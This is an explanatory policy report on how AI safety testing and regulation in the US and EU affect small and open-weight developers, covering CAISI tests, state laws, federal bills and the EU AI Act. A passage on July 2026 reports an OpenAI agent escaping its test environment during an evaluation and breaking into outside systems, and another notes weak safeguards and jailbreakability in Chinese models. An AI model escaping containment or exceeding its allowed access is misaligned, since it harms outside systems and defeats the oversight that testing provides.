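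White House adviser David Sacks and other critics warn that scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture. But Amodei rejected the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly, and an exemption for weaker models would remove most of the burden on small firms. The burden would still fall on developers approaching the frontier with open weights, who would face the same test as Anthropic but have fewer ways to fix a bad result.

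### A safe harbour in exchange for open weights

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes using tests to increase the supply of open models. It starts from the leading laboratories' request that Congress grant them an antitrust safe harbour, which would let competitors cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without liability under competition law.

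Under the proposal, a laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Predictability matters because, in the institute's view, one reason developers choose Chinese models is that American open releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around.

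Large companies that can easily afford testing would pay for it, and small firms could build on the tested open-weight model without paying for the original evaluation. Competition among hosting companies should also keep the price of using the model close to the cost of computing. Companies selling low-cost AI products, which a $5 million test could hurt most, would get the model weights for free.

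Independent open-weight developers might still suffer, because a startup such as Arcee AI would have to compete with regular free releases from laboratories that can spend a thousand times as much on training. The safe harbour would also let the largest competitors work together, so a regulator would have to make sure that they discussed only security. If a laboratory kept its protection after a model failed the evaluation, it could keep its weights private by submitting models that were likely to fail. Removing protection after a failure would give the laboratory a strong reason to press the evaluator for a pass.

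### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has mostly had to wait to test Chinese models until it could download the weights like anyone else. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared 22 days after the model. The table also draws on CAISI's pages about Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

| Model and developer | Timing of the test | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
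| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | November 2025, the month of its release | The most capable Chinese model when it appeared |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | April 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Report on 8 July 2026, after release on 16 June | Probably the most capable open-weight model at release, and similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026, jointly with Britain's AISI | Better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 |

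Kimi K3 is a partial exception. It launched on 16 July, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026), but Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July. Park's *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (2026) dates the joint assessment to 23 July. The testers therefore had results after the public could use the model but before the planned release of the weights, which cannot be recalled once published.

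Kimi K3 scored about 32% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. The top American models averaged about 76%, according to ThreatCluster. Kimi K3 was well behind, but its safeguards did not block offensive work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Neither government could make Moonshot, the model's developer, act on that finding.

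Moonshot's two-step release could suit American open-weight developers too. A developer could offer its model as a paid online service for a few weeks while outsiders tested it, then publish the weights. But it would need enough computers to serve customers, so a volunteer project would probably have to find a company to host the model.

A test after release does not delay the developer and requires hardly any work from it. An American laboratory that volunteers for the White House review can wait 30 days, while a Chinese competitor has no such wait. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost". The exemption itself can explain little of any such boost, because Chinese laboratories were unlikely to submit their models anyway.

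### Where customers would go

Customers who lose a small supplier of open-weight models may well move to a Chinese supplier, rather than to a large American one as critics of testing usually assume. Customers who want to keep data on their own computers and modify the model need weights they can download, which a subscription to a closed model does not provide. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open-source models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily.

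CAISI found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A model eight months behind the frontier is good enough for many routine jobs, such as sorting invoices or summarising calls, but it is a poor substitute for a frontier model at a security firm that needs the strongest tool available.

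The Manhattan Institute describes Chinese laboratories as already "the global default for open-weight AI", with developers increasingly starting from Alibaba's Qwen or from DeepSeek. Developers' choice of starting model is weak evidence of how much work the Chinese models do or what they replaced. American testing requirements didn't cause the shift, since American open-weight models faced none. Price and regular releases are better explanations. A new testing requirement in the United States could speed up the shift, but an exemption alone probably won't reverse it.

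Security concerns may keep some customers from using Chinese models. The institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. A bank might therefore choose an American or European open-weight model even at a higher price, or subscribe to a closed model instead of running its own.

Government restrictions on Chinese models would matter more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a compulsory test puts a small American open-weight developer with 1,000 customers out of business. Of those customers, 600 switch to Chinese models, 200 to other open-weight models and 200 to the largest American laboratories. If Washington also bars the Chinese models, the 600 have to choose again, and the largest laboratories could end up with as many as 800. The same test would then concentrate the market far more.

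Such restrictions are a real possibility. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. The administration has also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access unless the government granted a licence. The loss would affect researchers as well as businesses. Venkatasubramanian told Axios that it would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify open-weight models more freely than closed ones. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

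A milder idea from 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Amazon or Microsoft could take on that risk, but a single lawsuit could bankrupt a small hosting company. Small hosts would probably stop offering the models, and customers who wanted them would have to go to the largest cloud providers.

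## American laws and bills that exempt developers by size

The White House framework exempts developers based on how they release their models, while state legislatures and Congress have mostly exempted them by size. They measure size by the computing power used for a model, the money spent on development, or the developer's revenue. The choice of measure matters because a startup with billions in funding and no sales would count as small by revenue but large by spending.

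### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It covered fine-tuned versions of those models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the $1 million project in the earlier example would have been exempt.

The bill would have required developers to assess whether a covered model could cause catastrophic harm, and to put reasonable safeguards in place, before releasing it. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have overseen the system. These rules came close to compulsory pre-release testing, although developers would have run or commissioned the tests themselves.

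Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because of its size threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since small specialised models might be just as dangerous. Critics who worry about competition want a threshold high enough to leave small developers alone, so no single threshold can satisfy both objections.

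A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions by the time it releases the model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped control, normally within 15 days. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments in the report. SB 53 does not require a government test, an outside audit or permission to release a model.

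An earlier version of the bill set the revenue line at $100 million and required large developers to hire outside auditors. Legislators raised the line to $500 million and dropped the audit before passing the bill. These changes exempted a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue from the framework and the audit, but not from the short report or the duty to report incidents.

### New York and Illinois

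The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and an emphasis on disclosure. In a summary, the congressional sponsors of a federal bill list Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute on frontier safety.

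CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around publishing safety frameworks, even though federal officials have opposed state rules. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, treats California's choices in applying SB 53 as important for the rest of the country and for other governments.

These laws cost small developers little because they exempt most of them and require little of the rest. But California measures a developer's size by revenue alone, so a laboratory could raise $5 billion and train one of the most capable models in the world without being required to have a safety framework, because it has no product to bring in revenue yet.

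### The first federal proposals

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the much stronger Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that released such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill has no exemption for low revenue or spending, so a university that trained a model of that size would have the same duty as Google. A year later, the senators were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

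In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a lighter approach in a draft of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The draft called for private bodies known as independent verification organisations (IVOs) to audit and assess developers. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year would also have to publish safety frameworks, ArcaMax reported. Government testing remained voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

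The draft proposed a three-year ban on state laws regulating the development of AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). This ban, known as preemption, was the most disputed part of the draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. Groups representing industry and labour also opposed the draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026), so even if it favoured established companies, part of the industry did not want it.

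Attitudes in Congress changed in July 2026. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during an evaluation and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. On 21 July, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. One of the models involved was an unreleased prototype, so the incident also showed that laws that apply only at release don't cover damage a model does during development.

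### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill developed from the frontier section of the June draft, but it sorts developers into three tiers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of revenue. A large frontier developer must also have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, these thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending, which makes it harder to escape a tier by moving work into a subsidiary. Developers in each tier also have the duties of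 the tiers below it.

Four invented developers show how this works. Their revenue and spending are totals for the past 36 months.

| Developer | Tier | Owed before or at release | Owed at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model below 10²⁶ operations | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Model above 10²⁶, no revenue | Frontier developer | Public report on the model | Incident reports, normally within 72 hours |
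| Model above 10²⁶, $60 million in revenue, $1.2 billion in spending | Large | Public report, including results of its risk assessments | Incident reports, published framework, annual audit, registration, fee and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Model above 10²⁶, $20 billion in revenue, $50 billion in spending | Very large | The same report | All of these, plus an IVO assessment at least every six months |

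A developer whose models each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train has no obligations under the bill, even if it is one of the richest companies in the world and has spent billions on many medium-sized models. The bill would also not cover a small model with an unusually dangerous ability, which was Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

The developer with no revenue must publish its report and tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model. It does not have to write a framework or hire an auditor, and would not have to even if it had spent $20 billion, because both higher tiers require revenue as well as spending.

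The developer with $60 million in revenue averages $20 million a year, far below SB 53's $500 million line, so California does not require a framework from it. The federal bill would require it to publish a framework and have a yearly audit. By contrast, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $900 million over three years is a large developer in California but would be in the lowest federal tier.

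Registration could also be awkward for this developer. A privately held company, as startups usually are, must name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more. Securities law already requires investors in public companies to disclose large holdings, which narrows the difference.

The developer with $20 billion in revenue must give its verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer has 14 days to answer an assessment, and the verifier then has seven days to judge the answer. Supervision is continuous, but the developer can launch a model without waiting for a favourable assessment. None of the four developers needs permission for an ordinary release or has to submit a model to the government for testing first.

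### What the government could block

The July bill allows the commerce secretary to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if there is a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The power covers all three tiers, including the laboratory with no revenue.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the limits on this power. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary makes a new finding. The order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can request a rapid hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. These orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

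No law gave Anthropic these protections when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, but the company could call the treasury secretary. A startup without such contacts would gain more from a guaranteed hearing, though a 45-day order could still use up most of its cash.

The penalties also weigh more heavily on small developers. The maximum for breaking most of the bill's rules is $1 million per violation per day, whatever the developer's size. That is about 5% of a day's revenue for the developer with $20 billion and 18 times a day's revenue for the one with $60 million. A court could impose less, but a small company's lawyers would have to plan for the maximum.

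### What the revision changes

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version would not override stronger state laws, whereas the July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The revised bill still relies on private verifiers and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

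If the revision keeps the July tiers, the four developers would have the same federal duties as before, but they could have more state duties. The developer with $60 million in revenue would publish its federal framework and also meet California's reporting requirements. This would add little work, because the July bill requires similar reports.

The cost would grow if states adopted different rules. A state could revive SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, or require its own audit of developers that have no federal duties. It would then have to decide whom to exempt, and a developer just below the federal thresholds could exceed a state one. Scott Peters, one of the July bill's sponsors, presented uniform standards as an improvement on a patchwork of fifty states' rules. Uniform standards help a company that would otherwise pay for several versions of the same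 document, but they do little for a company below every threshold.

Support for the bill also depended on preemption. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but endorsed FRONTIER after the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, as Capitol Releases shows. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for compulsory independent audits, binding government standards and freedom for states to go further than federal law. FRONTIER's revision meets the request about states but not the one about standards.

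### Licensing, government testing and private verification

Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act the next day. The proposals differ most in who would examine a model and what could keep it off the market.

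| Proposal | Who would examine developers or models | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | The Department of Energy | Refusing to take part in the testing programme |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Private auditors for large developers, and licensed verifiers for very large ones | An emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private verifiers | A government order against a dangerous model |
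| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Lack of a government licence |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Failing government standards, or an order from the commerce secretary |

MONITOR would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach, which is officially voluntary. The change would matter to a small developer because it can now decline the review and still launch, but under a licensing law it would have to wait for a decision.

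The developer with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over three years spends about $33 million a month. If it had to wait two months for a licence, its costs during the wait would be roughly $67 million, more than its revenue for all three years. Not all of that money would be wasted, because its researchers could continue with the next model. But an investor would care far more about the delay than about a $5 million testing bill. A licensing law could reduce the harm by treating a model as approved if the agency doesn't respond by a deadline, though an overworked agency could then approve a dangerous model by accident.

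The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release. An evaluator who already knew the systems could start sooner than an outsider, and the developer would have less to prepare for each test. But the company would have to reveal more, since a government employee would see its unfinished work every day. If each evaluator cost $250,000 a year and each company needed two, evaluators for five companies would cost $2.5 million a year, a quarter of CAISI's present budget, and evaluators for twenty would use all of it.

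Developers increasingly use their newest models to write code and run experiments, so if testing delayed internal use, it would also slow work on the next model. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. The wait would give small developers time to prepare, but more companies might have crossed the threshold by then.

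The draft's most unusual provision would allow CAISI to make developers set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and keep to them. It responds to the fear that AI systems will soon improve themselves faster than people can follow. The effect on competition would depend on how the limits were designed. If every frontier developer had to keep to the same rate of growth, a company that was a year behind could never catch up. If the limit applied only above a certain level of capability, the leaders would have to slow down while their challengers closed the gap.

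SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A large company could pay a $100 million judgment, while a startup would probably go bankrupt and leave the victims with little. Insurance could protect both the startup and the victims, but an insurer might charge a high price to a developer it did not know.

### A small market for verifiers

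Private verification would need a new industry. Under the July FRONTIER text, an IVO must apply to the government for a licence, show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its methods and benchmarks. It can subcontract specialised work but stays responsible for it. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

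Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. Competition should also lower the price of verification. But there may be too few customers to support much of a market. In a review of OpenAI's similar blueprint, Khan counted roughly five frontier laboratories and suggested that a government assessor could be faster and more independent than private firms starting from scratch.

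If a verifier needs two clients to cover its costs, five laboratories can support only two verifiers. Each would lose a large part of its income if one client left, so it would have a strong reason not to offend its clients. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to regulators. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it has approved prove inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a proper remedy. Since the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits, the risk of losing the licence would be their main incentive to be honest.

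A shortage of IVOs would affect smaller developers indirectly. Large developers in the middle tier do not need a licensed IVO, but they need an annual audit by someone with experience in frontier safety, and the same few firms might do both jobs. The biggest companies could outbid middle-tier developers for those firms, but the added demand from the middle tier might also give new auditing firms enough work to start. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on capacity and barriers to entry in the IVO market.

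A shortage of IVOs would not stop developers from selling models under FRONTIER, because the duty to hire one begins a year after the government has licensed an IVO with the capacity to take a client. MONITOR also relies on private verifiers, but it requires approval before release. If that approval depended on the verifiers' reports, a shortage of verifiers would reduce the number of launches.

FRONTIER's verifiers would ask whether a developer reduces risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer can claim far greater benefits for a model with 500 million users than for a specialised model with 5,000, yet one malicious user might do equal damage with either. The July bill applies this test only to very large developers, but if a later law extended it to all developers, it would favour popular products over new ones.

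### Crossing a threshold

A threshold normally creates a sudden jump in costs, as in the earlier example of a company growing past $500 million in revenue, but FRONTIER's double test makes the jump relatively small. A developer that enters the middle tier has spent at least $1 billion in three years, or an average of at least $333 million a year. If the framework, audit and registration cost $5 million a year, they would raise its spending by at most 1.5%, which it could almost certainly afford.

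The bill requires the registration fee to cover the government's costs but does not say how to divide them among developers. If administration cost $2 million a year and ten developers shared it equally, each would pay $200,000. That is 1% of average annual revenue for the developer with $60 million in revenue over three years, and 0.003% for the one with $20 billion over the same period. A fee proportional to revenue would be fairer because each developer would pay the same percentage, and the bill does not prohibit one.

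Developers may try to stay below a size threshold. Few would turn away customers to keep their three-year revenue under $50 million, because growing companies expect to pass that figure anyway, but spending is easier to postpone. The bill counts security and evaluation costs as AI development spending, so a developer that has spent $990 million could cross the $1 billion threshold by spending $20 million to protect its model. Excluding those costs would be simple. Developers have little incentive to stop training just under 10²⁶ operations if passing that figure means publishing a report, but much more if it means needing a licence.

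As computing gets cheaper, more developers will gradually enter the lowest tier. As a rough illustration, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million hours of chip time and cost around $139 million, assuming a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. If the cost halves every two years, it falls to about $35 million after four years and $17 million after six. A company that could not afford to train such a model in 2026 might do so as an ordinary project in 2032.

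FRONTIER allows officials to raise its thresholds but not lower them, and they must consider raising them at least every two years. This protects small developers from an expansion of the law. But better training methods may let someone build a dangerous model with less computing power, and officials could not bring that model under the law unless Congress amended it.

### Companies that build on covered models

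Most small AI companies will never train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so these laws will affect them through the developers whose models they use. If compliance costs the largest of the four developers $20 million a year, it will spend 0.3% of its average annual revenue on compliance. Even if it passed the whole cost on to customers, a startup that spends $1 million a year on access would pay only about $3,000 more.

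A suspension would do far more harm. Unless an emergency order provides otherwise, it would also apply to models made by modifying the suspended model's weights, including by fine-tuning. A small company that had trained a legal assistant on top of a suspended model could lose its product even though it had done nothing wrong. The secretary can limit an order to particular uses or customers, which would be a sensible way to spare such companies if the danger came from other uses or customers.

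The July bill also leaves unclear whether some companies that modify models would become frontier developers. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to the computing power of the original training run plus that of later fine-tuning, so if a startup fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the result is a frontier model. But the startup counts as a frontier developer only if it "has trained" that model using the required computing power, and it did only the last, tiny part of the training.

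Under the broad reading, a company with two employees would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents within 72 hours, while under the narrow reading it would have no obligations. The bill requires regulations on which changes to a model need a new report, but these might not settle who counts as the developer. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that excludes computing power somebody else used. Without it, the bill's exemption for small firms is weakest for the open-weight companies that critics most want to protect.

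### Does a licence protect the companies that already have one?

According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in the early debate over ChatGPT. Critics have suspected ever since that large laboratories want licensing because they could get a licence more easily than a newcomer could. A licensing law would suit that strategy much better than a disclosure law, since it could delay a rival's product or keep it off the market.

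The sponsors of FRONTIER reply that their bill does not reach small companies. In a statement released with the bill, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that linking coverage to large investments in AI leaves "smaller innovators" free to build products instead of dealing with federal red tape. This reply is convincing for firms that train small models or rent access to large ones. It defends FRONTIER's disclosure rules better than it would defend a licence, because the companies just outside the leading group are the ones that could make the frontier more competitive. They would reach the threshold with little revenue and would need their first licence from officials who had worked with their rivals for years.

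*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, makes the case for strict rules on safety grounds. Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself. Maloy, her Republican co-sponsor, says the bill would give companies clear rules and have outsiders check their work. Clear rules would also help newcomers, which cannot find out in advance what the present unpublished framework requires of them.

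The large laboratories' recent lobbying does not fit the simplest version of the critics' theory, that these companies want a demanding licence to shut out rivals. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release harder than it is now. Anthropic could still prefer a weak national law to a strong one for ordinary business reasons, and Hashim suspected that it did.

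Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. If Congress chooses to require a licence, a deadline for licensing decisions and a right of appeal would help a new frontier developer more than raising the revenue threshold again, because a successful challenger will eventually exceed any threshold Congress sets.

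## The EU AI Act's evaluation duties for general-purpose models

The European Union already imposes the kind of binding duties that Congress is still debating. Its AI Act of 2024 requires companies that offer the most powerful models to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore them. The duties apply to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere.

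### The two levels of duty

The lower level covers general-purpose models of almost any size and does not require safety tests. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider, meaning the company that markets the model under its own name, must write technical documentation for regulators and separate documentation for businesses that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

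The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² operations and later raised it to 10²³, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). At the computing prices assumed earlier, where 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million, a training run of 10²² operations costs about $14,000 and one of 10²³ about $139,000. The higher threshold therefore exempts many university groups and tiny companies from even the paperwork.

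The upper level covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely through the European market. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or about $14 million of computing. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American laws and bills, and the EU sets no minimum for revenue or total spending. A startup with one $20 million training run and no customers would have no duties under California's SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, but in Europe it would have the same basic duties as Google.

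A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most capable and should be exempt from the extra duties. If the Commission agrees, those duties end. If it refuses, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so the provider can't safely delay the work while it waits for a decision.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when it falls below the compute threshold. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* lists the criteria, which include the number of users, the quality or size of the training data, and the model's autonomy. A small company with an unusually popular model could therefore become subject to the systemic-risk duties without training a larger one.

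The law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* points out that the threshold could be both too wide and too narrow. As models grow, more of them will cross it than the AI Office can easily supervise. But a developer can distil a large model into a small one with many of the same abilities that uses far less computing power, and the computing used for the large model does not count towards the threshold. A specialised model for finding software flaws may fall outside the upper level because it is not general-purpose. This gap benefits small specialised developers, but it leaves out some of the models that the American cyber review was set up to cover.

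### What a provider does before and after release

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the duties in the Act itself. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, which include adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it do harm), and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission accepted as one way to show compliance. The table follows the code's safety chapter, as set out by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The two-week notification comes from the Act.

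| When | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross 10²⁵ operations | Notifies the Commission |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | Completes a framework for managing risks |
| Before release | Evaluates the model, estimates the risks and decides whether they are acceptable |
| By the day of release | Sends the AI Office a report on the model |
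| After release | Monitors the model and reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| At least every six months | Updates the report, if the model is among its most capable and has changed |

The provider tests the model with and without safeguards, as CAISI does. It might also run an experiment to measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. The provider then compares the results with the risk levels defined in its own framework, leaving a safety margin in case the test missed something. It has promised that if the risk is too high, it will add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict or withhold the model.

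The provider should also bring in independent evaluators. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives two exceptions: the model is about as safe as one that already complies with the code, or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first will usually be easier for established developers to use, because they can compare a new model with their own previous one, which they know in detail. The second helps small developers, because one that cannot get an evaluator during a shortage can explain this in its report and still release its model.

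### Supervision without approval

The provider decides whether to release the model. The AI Office receives a report but does not have to approve it, and the model can go on sale the same day. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith and has at least received a short version that justifies the release. Slaughter and May contrast this with the outside testing that Britain and the United States arrange, which they think could have greater force, particularly when competition pushes companies to release quickly.

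For a small developer, this system avoids most of the delay discussed in earlier sections. A company usually knows before it starts training that a model will cross 10²⁵ operations, so it can notify the Commission then and write its framework while the model trains. Testing still takes time, but the company sets the timetable, can begin on unfinished versions, and does not have to wait for an understaffed agency.

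The disclosure requirements are a heavier burden. The AI Office is entitled to an unredacted report, including the techniques the company plans to use over the next six months, which would be valuable to a competitor. The Act requires officials to keep this information confidential. Under the code of practice, providers should also give outside researchers free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process.

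Better technology may make such access less risky. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes a pilot that Google DeepMind began in August with Singapore's AI safety institute and others. They ran the test in a secure computing environment that hid the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. The pilot used a small Gemini model on Google's own cloud service. A startup would need an equivalent it could rent cheaply, preferably from someone other than a competitor.

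### The powers that began in August 2026

The AI Office promised that during the first year it would work with companies that had signed the code and not treat incomplete compliance as a breach. That period is over. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not require anyone to approve a model before sale, but it now allows the Commission to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

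The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, that is €300 million. For one with €50 million, it is €15 million, or 30% of its revenue. The Commission has to set a proportionate fine and would be unlikely to demand the maximum from a small company that made an honest mistake. But investors still have to consider the risk, and below €500 million in revenue, the maximum fine becomes a larger share of revenue as the company gets smaller.

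Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This slightly favours established developers, because a newcomer's first model gets no grace period. The advantage is small if models become outdated within months.

### Relief for smaller companies

The code makes allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees, and for "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. Both categories also have limits on revenue or assets. These companies can put less detail in their model reports and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring. They can also assign oversight to a single director, rather than to a board committee as a large company would. The September accord in Washington has no similar allowances, although only very large companies have signed it.

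This is useful to a well-funded startup, since 50 people with enough money for computing can train a model above the threshold. But they still have to do the evaluation, which is probably most of the cost, so a shorter report saves them little.

Another provision helps any developer that is behind the leaders, whatever its size. A provider does not have to follow the code's security measures for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are public, because a thief could download the better model instead. Protecting weights from well-equipped thieves is expensive, so this exemption may be worth more to a small laboratory than all the relief for small companies.

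Companies that adapt other people's models have the strongest protection. In the Commission's view, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model exactly at the 10²⁵ threshold, that much computing power would cost about $4.6 million, so the $1 million fine-tuning project from the earlier example would be exempt from these duties. Even a company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes. The FRONTIER Act leaves this question unclear, and Congress could adopt the European approach.

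### Where the open-source exemption ends

Providers of open-source models below the upper level do not have to write the two sets of technical documentation or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model for free. A developer that publishes weights but forbids some commercial uses would probably not qualify.

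An open-weight model loses its exemption at the upper level, above 10²⁵ operations, and has the same duties as a closed one. This is the opposite of the White House's approach. The European rule makes more sense on safety grounds, because publishing a model is irreversible, but it is harder on a startup that competes with the closed laboratories by giving its best model away.

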